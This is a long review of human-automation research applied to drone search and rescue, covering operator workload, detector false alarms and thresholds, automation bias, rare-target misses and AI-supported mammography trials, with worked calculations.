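Researchers have also reduced workload without any AI interpretation. *Leveraging Augmented Reality for Improved Situational Awareness During UAV-Driven Search and Rescue* (Nalamothu, Sontha and colleagues, 2024) tested a better way for the person watching the drone video to direct a searcher on the ground. Sixteen graduate students worked in pairs. One watched live video from a real drone while the other searched on foot for a "victim" (a six-foot poster) and a replica gun.

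The watcher had to describe each place in words over the radio, but with the new system could click on it in the video instead. The software calculated the coordinates, and the searcher's augmented reality headset overlaid a tall virtual column on their view of that spot. When the victim was behind one of many similar trees, the median search time fell from 164 to 88 seconds. When the victim was near a statue, which was easy to describe over the radio, it fell from 161 to 129 seconds.

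In the radio study, where a human did all the recognizing, average mental demand fell from 63 to 46, effort from 59 to 36 and frustration from 60 to 24, an average drop of 25 points. Saha and colleagues used the same three scales, and the ratings in their study, converted to a range of 0 to 100, fell by an average of 24 points with the vision-language model.

The students felt they had performed better with the radio, even though they were usually faster with the headset. A questionnaire limited to the three scales above would not have shown this. Nalamothu and colleagues suggest that more training would help. With only eight teams and a fairly open search area, the study is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a forest. However, it uses real drone video, unlike the trials of AI help described above.

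In *Impact of Gaze-Based Interaction and Augmentation on Human-Robot Collaboration in Critical Tasks*, Jena, Reitmann and Topp (2025) found a large improvement in the search itself. Eighteen participants used a ground robot with a camera to look for three trapped people in a simulated disaster area. In one version, they steered the robot by turning their heads and confirmed each command with a key. In the other, they had six camera views, and the display blurred those that showed nothing important.

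With the blurred display, participants found 47 of 54 trapped people, compared with 20 of 54 when they steered with their heads. The average time fell from 679 to 274 seconds, and the NASA-TLX workload score fell from 53.9 to 33.4. Part of this improvement is due to how awkward the head steering was, since participants described it as slow to turn. The two setups also differed in several ways, so the effect of the blurring alone is unknown.

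The blurring also depended on perfect information. The researchers had placed the trapped people and hazards in the simulation, so the display never blurred a view that contained a trapped person. Participants still missed 7 of the 54, or 13 percent. A real system would need a detector to decide which views to blur. Suppose it found 45 percent of people, as Venkat and Anjali's detector did in new locations, and participants then found 87 percent of the people in the sharp views and nobody in the blurred ones. They would find 0.45 × 0.87 = 39 percent of the trapped people, almost the same as the 37 percent they found when steering with their heads. This example is crude, but it shows that a display that works very well with perfect information could lose nearly all its benefit with a realistic detector. Some participants wanted to look at the blurred views to check the system's choices, and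 allowing this would help.

| Study | Help | Compared with | Drop in workload, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Search result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Plans from a language model, with human review | Writing code by hand | 43 | 94.8% of survivors found, up from 93.1% |
| Saha and colleagues | Advice from a vision-language model | Map display and terminal window | 24 (three scales) | Not reported |
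| Nalamothu and colleagues | Markers in a headset | Radio | 25 (three scales) | Median time 88 s, down from 164 s, in the harder task |
| Jena and colleagues | Blurring of unimportant camera views | Steering with the head | 20 | 47 of 54 people found, up from 20 |

The points are not strictly comparable, since each group of participants did a different task and used its own version of the questionnaire. Still, replacing an awkward tool with a convenient one can lower workload by 20 points or more, even without software that understands pictures. Easier controls also lower workload. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 people guided a group of robots either by steering directly or by giving ready-made commands to a robot that herded the others. The commands reduced the average workload rating from 11.87 to 9.66 on a 21-point scale, equivalent to about 11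 points on a 100-point scale.

None of the trials in the table isolated what AI interpretation contributes. To do that, researchers would need to give all operators the same good display and controls, and show the software's conclusions to only half of them.

### Errors, real pictures and enough targets

The help in most of these trials was also better than it would be in the field, because it used facts from the simulator. A study that includes only correct advice can show how much operators gain from good software but not how much they lose when it fails, which can be a lot. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) had people judge poorly lit scenes in a virtual reality drone surveillance task. When the AI cue was wrong, individuals were right only 43.5 percent of the time on average, less often than if they had guessed. A majority vote of eight people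 was 99 percent accurate with correct cues but 43 percent accurate with wrong ones, because the same cue had misled most of them.

People can also make mistakes by rejecting correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an identification experiment with samples from the US Military Academy and the general public. Both groups were more likely to reject correct AI advice than to accept incorrect advice. A trial therefore needs enough correct and incorrect AI outputs to measure both kinds of mistake.

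*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) offers a useful design for comparing false alarms with misses. In one experiment, 33 participants looked at railway scenes in which software had highlighted the people it detected. The researchers put false alarms on almost exactly the same images they had used for misses in an earlier experiment. The two kinds of error were therefore equally frequent and appeared in equally difficult images, so a difference in participants' responses could not be due to the images.

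Rescue trials should use images from real searches. According to Venkat and Anjali, these images include conditions that standard test sets rarely contain, such as slanting views from below the treetops where the canopy is dense. A simulated victim who stands out will make both the software and the operator look better than they are.

The trial also has to be large enough to detect a change in misses. Suppose operators miss 10 percent of people when they search the images alone, and a rescue service wants to know whether they miss 15 percent when software searches first. This would mean five more people overlooked in every hundred. The number of target presentations needed in each condition, with and without the software, is approximately:

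n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

A target presentation is one occasion when a person is in the images and the operator could report them. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, which is its chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The second bracket reflects how much the two miss rates would vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a rise half as large would take about four times as many presentations.

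Jena and colleagues had 54 presentations per condition, more than enough to show a jump from 20 finds to 47. But if operators normally missed 10 percent of people, a trial of that size would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in misses only if the miss rate rose to about 31 percent. Such a trial could show no significant difference even if the software doubled the number of people overlooked.

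The figure of 680 also assumes that the presentations are independent. They are not if one operator sees many of them, because a careless operator will miss more people than a careful one. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of targets each operator sees and ρ measures how similar one operator's results are to each other. With 40 targets per operator and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 2.95, so the trial needs about 2,000 presentations per condition, or 50 operators instead of 17. Having every operator work both with and without the software would reduce this number, because each person's general skill would affect both results. The researchers would then need two equally difficult sets of pictures and would have to vary which condition came first.

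Most pictures in a real search show no one, and a trial should reflect this so that any vigilance decrement shows up in the results. If one image in 50 contained a person, an operator would have to look through 2,000 images to see 40 targets. At 10 seconds per image, this would take about five and a half hours, or about 280 hours per condition for 50 operators. Each operator would work much longer than in the ten-minute missions in the studies above, but the work would be comparable to reviewing the images from one drone survey.

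## Missed people, false alarms and the operator's time

In many real searches, far fewer than one image in 50 shows the missing person. A drone survey may produce thousands of images, with the person in only one. This rarity greatly lowers the share of alerts that are real, even with a good detector.

A hit is an image containing a person that the software flags, and a miss is one that it doesn't flag. A false alarm is a flagged image with no person in it. The base rate is the share of all images that contain a person.

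### Why most alerts are false

Here is an invented example. A drone takes 3,000 images, and one of them shows the hiker. The detector flags 90 percent of images that contain a person and wrongly flags 2 percent of empty ones. The share of alerts that are real is:

share real = b × s ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (1 in 3,000), s is the detector's hit rate (0.9) and f is its false alarm rate (0.02). In 3,000 images, the detector raises about 60 false alerts and at most one real one, so only 1.5 percent of its alerts are real. For half of them to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one empty image in 3,300. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) describes the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that most warnings are false, even from a sensitive system with a low false alarm rate.

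The alerts still save a lot of time. Checking about 60 of them at 15 seconds each takes 15 minutes, while viewing all 3,000 images for 3 seconds each takes 150 minutes. Real viewing is slower. Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues (2020), in *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS*, report that Croatian mountain rescuers need 5 to 45 seconds per image and collect more than 2,000 images per search day. Each day of flying therefore requires between 3 and 25 hours of viewing.

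A search for a climber in the Italian Alps had similar proportions to the invented example. According to India TV's *How artificial intelligence helped locate a missing Italian climber* (2026), software went through more than 2,600 drone photographs within hours and flagged dozens of spots. One was a red object, which a second drone flight confirmed was the climber's helmet, and rescuers found his body nearby. The helmet would count as a false alarm for a program that looked only for people, so some "false alarms" are useful clues. *First Successful Rescue of a Lost Person Using the Human Detection System* (Niedzielski and colleagues, 2021) describes how software helped a Polish team search 782 drone photographs and find a 65-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease alive after more than 24 hours outdoors.

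Alerts stop saving time when there are too many of them. If checking an alert takes 15 seconds and looking at an image without one takes 3, the software saves time only if it flags fewer than 20 percent of the images. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* describes a search in Japan in which a program that picked out unusual colors flagged 5,234 of 18,759 images, or 28 percent. Checking those at 15 seconds each would take 22 hours, while looking at every image for 3 seconds would take 16. The reviewers checked all 5,234 and found nothing worth passing on. Two versions of a person detector flagged 1,522 and 1,377 images. The reviewers sent four of these to the search teams, but the hiker was still missing when the paper came out.

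Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, tested four detectors on 4,400 forest images without people. These detectors search for objects named in a written list. At the same score threshold and without special training, one detector flagged a "person" in every image, two did so in 43 and 27 percent of images, and the fourth did so in none. In images that did contain people, the fourth ranked possible people as well as the others did, so its scores probably just run lower, and the same threshold might make it miss real people too.

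The list of search terms also affected the number of false alarms. After training on forest images, one detector made about 5,200 false "person" detections when the researchers asked only for a person, but about 300 when they also asked for clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags. Most of the 5,200 were belongings that the researchers had laid out on the forest floor. Nearly all the images contained such belongings, so the false alarm rates might be lower in a forest without them.

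### The chance of finding the person

An operator with a detector can find the hiker in two ways: by confirming a true alert, or by spotting the hiker in an image the software did not flag. The chance of a find is therefore:

P = s·v + (1 − s)·r

As before, s is the detector's hit rate. The chance that the operator confirms a true alert is v, and r is the chance that residual search, the operator's own check of places without alerts, finds a person the detector missed.

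Suppose an operator without software finds 70 percent of people. The numbers in this table are also invented:

| Situation | s | v | r | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.875 |
| Under trees | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Under trees, with a full residual search | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

On open ground, the software raises the chance of finding a person from 70 to 87.5 percent. Under trees, the operator's work is just as easy, but the chance falls from 70 to 65 percent. The software detects 60 percent of the people there, and the operator confirms 95 percent of them instead of finding 70 percent, which adds 15 percentage points. But the operator finds only 20 percent of the people the software misses, instead of 70 percent, which subtracts 20 points. At this detection rate, the software makes the search worse whenever r, the share of people missed by the software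 that the operator finds, is below about 0.33.

To keep r at 0.7, the operator has to look at the unflagged images as carefully as before. In the example of 3,000 images, this takes 147 minutes, and checking the alerts takes another 15. The total of 162 minutes is slightly more than the 150 needed without the software, so alerts used this way help to find people but don't save time.

The experiment by Gotovac and colleagues gives real values for the formula. They staged searches in Herzegovina with 31 "missing" people in 203 drone images and showed the images to 48 participants, with boxes from a detector on half of the image sets. The detector alone found 28 of the 31 people, or 90 percent, but it also drew 370 false boxes. Only 7 percent of its boxes were therefore correct, and that share would have been lower if fewer than 23 of the images had contained people.

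On average, participants found 66 percent of the people without the software's boxes and 72 percent with them, and the time per set fell from 1,495 to 1,110 seconds. With the software marking 90 percent of the people, participants must have overlooked or rejected between about 20 and 31 percent of those it marked, however many unmarked people they found. Half of the participants with the boxes missed a marked person at the very edge of an image. If an operator confirms 78 percent of marked people and finds 20 percent of unmarked ones, the detector has to mark 86 percent of people before it improves on an operator who finds 70 percent alone. If the operator confirms 95 percent of marked people, the detector has to mark only 67 percent.

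One figure for r comes from a single person the detector missed. Of the participants who saw the image without boxes, 44 percent found this person, compared with 19 percent of those who saw it with boxes around other things. The case is extreme, because Gotovac and colleagues picked it from the images with the worst results, but it suggests that people the software misses can also be harder for humans to see. The 0.7 in the last row of the table may therefore be optimistic even for a careful operator.

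The results also differed by location. At Popovo polje, where the detector found 10 of 11 people, the boxes raised the participants' average from 54 to 72 percent. At Stolac, where it found 8 of 10, the average was 76 percent without boxes and 63 percent with them. Different participants saw the two versions, which may explain part of the gap, but at Stolac the software does seem to have made the search worse while saving time.

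False alarms matter as well as misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) cites an analysis by Sorkin and Woods in which a person with an alarm did better than a person alone only if the false alarm rate was fairly low. Operators who get too many false alarms may start to ignore alerts, which lowers v.

All these comparisons assume that the operator would otherwise have looked at every image. Suppose the operator has 150 minutes and two surveys of 3,000 images each, and the hiker is equally likely to be in either. Without software, the operator can view only one survey and has a 35 percent chance (0.5 × 0.7) of finding the hiker. Checking only the alerts from both surveys takes 30 minutes and gives a 57 percent chance, even with the weak detector under trees. Software that misses many people can still be worth using on images that nobody would have had time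 to view.

### Choosing a threshold

A miss may cost a life and a false alarm costs only seconds, so it might seem that the threshold should be as low as possible. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, review the usual approach, which sets a threshold from the base rate and the costs and benefits of each outcome. In its simplest form, an image is worth checking if:

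chance that it shows the person > cost of a check ÷ cost of a miss

If a rescue service would spend 100 hours checking images to avoid one miss, a 15-second check is worthwhile for any image with more than a 1 in 24,000 chance of showing the hiker. In the example, the chance for an average image is 1 in 3,000, so the rule would have the operator check almost everything. But the operator's time is limited and the hiker gets colder during the search, so a false alarm should be measured by what the operator could have found in those 15 seconds.

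It is therefore more useful to compare what each extra minute adds. The next table shows three invented settings for the same 3,000 images, with v at 0.95 and no residual search:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | False alerts | Checking time | Chance of a find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.2% | 6 | 2 min | 57% |
| Medium | 90% | 2% | 60 | 15 min | 86% |
| Low | 97% | 20% | 600 | 150 min | 92% |

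Lowering the threshold from high to medium is clearly worthwhile, because it adds 29 percentage points for 13 more minutes. Lowering it from medium to low takes 135 more minutes and adds about 7 points. The operator could spend almost the same time looking at every unflagged image for 3 seconds. With r at 0.7, this would also add 7 points, and it could reveal a person the detector scored near zero. But r is probably lower than 0.7 for people the detector missed. Likewise, v would probably not stay at 0.95 for someone checking 600 alerts of which one is real.

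The trade-off can be worse with real detectors. When Venkat and Anjali lowered the threshold of their two-model system for mountain images, recall rose from 54 to 62 percent, but false detections rose from 0.64 to 1.15 per image. Over 3,000 images, that is about 1,500 more false detections for an 8-percentage-point gain in recall.

Filtering out false alarms has a similar effect to raising the threshold. *Real-Time On-Drone Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection for Wilderness Search and Rescue* (Liu, Kyere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a volunteer rescue team in Quinhagak, Alaska, where missing people often wear camouflage or insulated clothing that ordinary and thermal cameras miss. The camera records more than a hundred narrow color bands, and the software looks for materials that differ from their surroundings. To avoid reporting every unusual pixel, the software keeps only dense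 clusters, such as a pixel whose eight neighbors are also unusual.

In one scene, 56 percent of the system's detections were real search clues, such as clothing or fishing gear, and it found 55 percent of the clues present. In the other, 99 percent of its detections were real, but it found only 29 percent of the clues. An operator would probably be pleased with the alerts in the second scene, but couldn't tell from them that the system had missed most of the clues. The share of detections that were real would also be lower over empty tundra, because Liu and colleagues used scenes they knew contained clues.

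A rescue service can use different thresholds during and after the flight. During the flight, a high threshold limits interruptions and still lets the pilot turn back to a likely spot. After landing, the team can lower the threshold and review the recorded images from the highest score down for as long as it has time. Thresholds often produce more false alarms in new places, so the crew could also adjust them on site. Venkat and Anjali propose doing this with images known to be empty, but have not yet tested it.

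### When alerts arrive too fast

An operator who needs 15 seconds per alert can check four a minute. Venkat and Anjali's system produces 77 false detections a minute, so software would have to merge or discard 95 percent of them to bring the rate down to four.

Even four alerts a minute is too many, because alerts bunch together, as requests from several drones do. With the same kind of random variation as in the earlier five-drone example, an alert waits 15 seconds on average when two arrive per minute. At three per minute, the average wait is 45 seconds, during which a drone at the recommended search speed flies 90 to 225 meters. At 3.6 per minute, the average wait is 135 seconds. The spot will often have left the screen by the time the operator gets to the alert, so the system has to save the image and position with each one.

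When more than four alerts arrive per minute, the queue keeps growing. At six per minute, a 20-minute flight produces 120 alerts. The operator checks 80 of them during the flight and needs another ten minutes after landing for the other 40. That delay may be acceptable, but some systems let alerts expire, and then a third of them are never checked. On open ground, this would in effect lower the detector's hit rate from 0.9 to 0.6, and the chance of a find would be 65 percent, the same as with the weak detector under trees.

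Operators can try to keep up by giving up residual search or by spending less time on each alert, which makes them more likely to reject a real one. Sorting the queue by score lets them check the most likely sightings first. But if warm rocks keep triggering alerts with higher scores, a low-scoring alert for a half-hidden hiker may stay at the bottom until the drone has landed, so the queue also needs a limit on how long any alert can wait.

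## Why operators miss what the software misses

Detection software can make its users worse both at confirming true alerts and at spotting people the software has not flagged. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s, mostly in flight simulators and in laboratory searches for rare objects.

### When no alarm sounds

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, worked with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick on the best-known experiment. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes how 80 students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed one button when they passed a waypoint, and pressed another when a gauge went into the red.

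Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes, but said that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction for another 6.

Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events on average, or 41 percent. Students without it missed 0.18, or 3 percent, although both groups had the same gauges. Those with the aid also obeyed 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, or 65 percent, even though a glance at the gauges or map would have shown the mistake. Skitka calls missing an event an omission error and obeying a wrong instruction a commission error, and treats both as automation bias.

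The aid still improved the overall score:

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no announcement | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| **All events** | **100** | **88.7** | **83.7** |

The students gave 11 more correct responses where the aid was right and 6 fewer where it was wrong. But both groups rated the task's difficulty and their own effort about the same, and the aid did not improve their steering.

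Blind faith does not explain the errors. On average, students thought the aid announced 81 percent of events, when it really announced 94 percent. Those who said it let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and those who thought it often gave wrong instructions made fewer. (Skitka's text describes this last relationship the other way round, but the negative correlations in the results fit only this reading.)

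Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists several explanations from Skitka's team. People take mental shortcuts, put less effort into a job they share, and tend to treat a computer as an authority. If sharing a job is part of the problem, adding another person may not solve it. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka compared people working alone with crews of two. The second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, so the experiment didn't test two people who only watch. In a small rescue team, though, the second person usually has another job too.

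Professional pilots make the same mistake. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that the warning alone did not justify a shutdown.

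Automation bias overlaps with complacency, which means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both to the way people divide their attention. They found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete with the monitoring, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. Drone operators face this competition when they have to fly and answer the radio while watching the picture.

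Words like "complacency" make these misses sound like a fault of character. Alberdi (2009) objects to the similar term "over-reliance" because it can misdescribe why people miss what an alerting system misses, and so lead to the wrong remedy. One alternative explanation is that operators sensibly spend less time on images that a good detector leaves unflagged, because the lack of a flag is real evidence that the hiker isn't there. In the earlier example, an image's chance of showing the hiker falls from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 29,000 if the detector doesn't flag it.

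When the detector is weak, the lack of a flag is much poorer evidence that an image is empty. With the 45 percent hit rate that Venkat and Anjali measured in new locations, the chance that an unflagged image shows a person falls only to about 1 in 5,300. The screen looks the same whether the detector is strong or weak, so an operator who learned on open ground how far to trust unflagged images may hurry through the forest images too.

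### A marked target hides an unmarked one

Cues can cause misses even when the operator intends to search everything. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel flew a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets. The display marked some of the targets. These cues were always right in one condition and right 75 percent of the time in another.

The cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones, an effect known as attentional tunneling. When the cues were less reliable, both the benefit and the tunneling shrank. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000), a dissertation that Wickens supervised, describes the same pattern. People were more likely to find an unexpected target that appeared with a marked object when the cues were only partly reliable, apparently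 because people who doubt a cue look around more.

The same thing seems to have happened in the Croatian image experiment, where people were less than half as likely to find the person the detector had missed if the image had boxes around other things. Oveisi and Manjunatha's players also looked less at the game once they had a chat window to read.

In a real search, the unexpected target may be a clue rather than a person. Software that looks only for people would not mark a clue like the red helmet in the Italian Alps, and an operator busy judging boxes around rocks might well miss it too.

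Better pictures may not help operators find what the software misses. The 2001 experiment also varied how realistic the terrain looked, and people relied more on reliable cues when it looked more realistic. Drone video shows real terrain, so operators may rely on the software's boxes more than people rely on cues in a crude simulator.

### Rare targets are easy to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is another problem for drone surveys, separate from the software. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied the share of pictures in a search task that contained a target. When that share fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, misses rose from 7 percent to 30 percent.

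Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes. They separated two things that can cause a miss:

- **Sensitivity** is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. It did not change significantly when targets were rare.
- **The criterion** is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. It rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large effect.

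So people can still tell a hiker from a rock, but they need stronger evidence before reporting one. Suppose searchers miss 7 percent of targets and raise false alarms on 5 percent of empty pictures. If their criterion then rises until they miss 30 percent, with no change in sensitivity, their false alarm rate would fall to about 0.5 percent under the standard signal detection model. Because nearly all the pictures are empty, they would give more right answers overall, but they would also be more likely to miss an injured person.

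A leading theory also includes a second threshold, which sets how long a person looks before giving up. Rescuers who go through thousands of photographs can easily lower it without noticing.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, which may mean that some weak results were never published, and Caruso and colleagues could analyze fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. But they found no significant difference between novices and professionals. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe mixed the same mammograms into different sets of pictures. Specialists missed 30 percent of the cancers during normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12 percent of the same cancers when many of the pictures contained one. *Reducing the low-prevalence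 effect with probe trials* reports that the effect is stubborn and also occurs among airport screeners.

Most laboratory studies of rare targets use rates between 2 and 5 percent, far above the rate in a drone survey. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players found those 30 items 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. A hiker in one of 3,000 drone images appears 0.03 percent of the time. But a rescuer knows that someone is missing and is looking for one kind of target instead of 78, so the game may exaggerate the problem.

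Detection software changes how rare the hiker is in the images an operator checks. In the example, about 1 in 67 alerts is real, a much higher rate than in the original 3,000 images. The hiker is about ten times rarer in the unflagged images than in the original set. The rare-target effect should therefore weaken when operators check alerts and strengthen when they search the unflagged images, though real alerts would still be about as rare as the targets that people missed 30 percent of the time in the 2005 study.

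Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion rose more when people learned after each picture whether they had been right, presumably because this kept reminding them how rare targets were. During a flight, operators get this kind of feedback mainly on alerts. Each time they look closer and find another rock, they are reminded that alerts are usually wrong, so their criterion could keep rising for the images most likely to show the hiker.

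### What false alarms and misses do to an operator

Operators show compliance when they act on an alarm system's alerts, and reliance when they assume all is well because it hasn't raised one. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens used two drone simulations to study how false alarms affect compliance and how misses affect reliance.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) used eye tracking to see where pilots directed their attention. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a drone to a series of locations, searched the ground for small camouflaged targets on the way, and watched gauges for failures. One group had no aid. A second had an alarm that caught every gauge failure and gave no false alarms. The other two had alarms that were 60 percent reliable. Over ten events, one gave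 three false alarms and one miss, and the other gave three misses and one false alarm.

| Average result | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking time spent on the search picture | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Looking time spent on the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Ground targets found in quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Gauge failures noticed in busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
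| Time to first look at the gauges in busy periods | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |

In busy periods, pilots whose alarm often gave false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with a perfect alarm. They also spent about 7 seconds longer checking the gauges before they responded. Pilots whose alarm mostly missed failures still looked within 4 seconds when it sounded.

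Those pilots did not trust the alarm's silence, so they looked at the gauges more than pilots without an alarm did, which left less time for the search picture. They found 61 percent of the ground targets, compared with 89 percent for pilots without an alarm. Each group had only about ten pilots, and the differences in targets found were not statistically significant (p = 0.10), so this result is only suggestive.

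The two effects overlap. Pilots who got frequent false alarms looked at the gauges about as often as pilots without an aid, so the alarm saved them almost no attention, even though it missed very little. Wickens and colleagues suspect that false alarms make people distrust the whole system, even when it is silent.

The simulator's alarm monitored the gauges while the operator also had to search the picture, but in a rescue the software monitors the search picture itself. An operator who distrusts the software when it reports nothing would therefore look back at the picture, which helps catch what the software missed but takes attention away from the flying and the radio.

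The pilots also had good reason to know about the misses. The researchers told them which kind of error their alarm tended to make, and if a pilot overlooked a failure for 30 seconds, the screen flashed red and a loud alarm sounded. A rescue operator gets no such warning when the drone flies past a hiker, and may never find out about the miss. Operators can recognize a false alarm as soon as they check it. With experience, they will probably learn to take alerts less seriously, but will learn little about how far to trust the software when it's silent.

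### Is an aid below 70 percent reliability worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon also pooled earlier studies of imperfect alarms and estimated that an aid less than about 70 percent reliable is worse than no aid. This figure has become a popular rule of thumb and has held up reasonably well as a rough average for alarms in laboratory tasks. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold slightly higher, at about 75 percent, and warns that people may keep depending on an aid that falls below it.

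Skitka's experiment allows a rough check. The aid gained the students 11.2 correct responses over 88 events, or 0.127 per event, and cost them 6.2 over the 12 events where it failed, or 0.516 per event. The gains and losses cancel out when the share of failures is:

break-even share = 0.127 ÷ (0.127 + 0.516) ≈ 0.20

That would put the threshold at 80 percent reliability. But students who saw the aid fail more often would presumably have checked it more, so each failure would have done less harm and the threshold would be lower. The result is close enough to 70 or 75 percent to make those figures plausible for this sort of task.

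The threshold changes with workload, though. Both of the 60 percent reliable alarms in the eye-tracking study were below it, but they still helped in quiet periods. Pilots noticed every gauge failure with or without an alarm, but responded in about 3 seconds with one and about 7 without. In busy periods, pilots noticed 42 percent of failures with one alarm and 58 percent with the other, compared with 92 percent with no alarm. An aid that helps during a calm survey flight can therefore be much worse than no aid when the operator is also handling a battery warning and a radio call.

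For image search, the bigger problem is that "reliability" has no single meaning. The detector in the example, with its 90 percent hit rate and 2 percent false alarm rate, classifies 98 percent of the 3,000 images correctly. A broken detector that never raises an alert would classify 2,999 of them correctly, or 99.97 percent, but would find nothing. If reliability instead means the share of alerts that are correct, the working detector scores only 1.5 percent. In the Croatian experiment, the boxes helped slightly on average even though most of them were wrong.

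A rescue service told that a detector is "95 percent reliable" therefore can't compare that figure with the 70 percent rule. It needs separate hit and false alarm rates, measured in terrain like its own.

### More automation, worse failures

These experiments mostly compared having an aid with not having one. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. As automation took over more of the work, people performed better in routine operation and tended to have a lower workload, but they did worse when the automation failed and had poorer situation awareness. Researchers nicknamed this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall.

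The harm was most likely when automation went from analyzing information to choosing an action. Drone software chooses an action when it dismisses a weak detection and flies on, as in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*. An operator can look at a wrong detection box and overrule it, but can't do the same for a dismissed detection once the drone has left.

Missing a hiker also differs from the failures in most automation experiments. When an autopilot fails, the aircraft drifts off course or a gauge moves, which an attentive person can notice. But if a detector misses someone, the display looks the same as it would over empty ground.

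The meta-analysis does not show that a rescue service should avoid automation. If failures are rare enough, the gains from automation in routine operation outweigh the harm from failures, as they did for the students in Skitka's study.

### What happened in breast screening

The best evidence that this can work with pictures comes from breast screening, where radiologists search for rare and sometimes faint signs of cancer. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI software marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskier ones. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that earlier results from the trial showed 44 percent less reading work and 29 percent more cancers detected, with no increase in false positives.

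Interval cancers are breast cancers discovered between screenings, after radiologists found nothing, so they are the closest equivalent to a missed hiker. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) covers almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to have their mammograms read with or without AI. The final count was 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

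This is a ratio of 0.88, with an uncertainty range of 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support may have reduced missed cancers by about a third or increased them by almost a fifth. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 percent. The trial showed that any increase was within that limit, but not that AI support reduced missed cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose significantly, from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. Based on the published rates, radiologists found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. So most of the improvement came from finding additional cancers, most of which would apparently not have been diagnosed before the next screening. For a rescue service, the more relevant result is that radiologists did far less reading with no clear rise in misses.

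This seems to contradict laboratory evidence that wrong AI advice misleads radiologists badly. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

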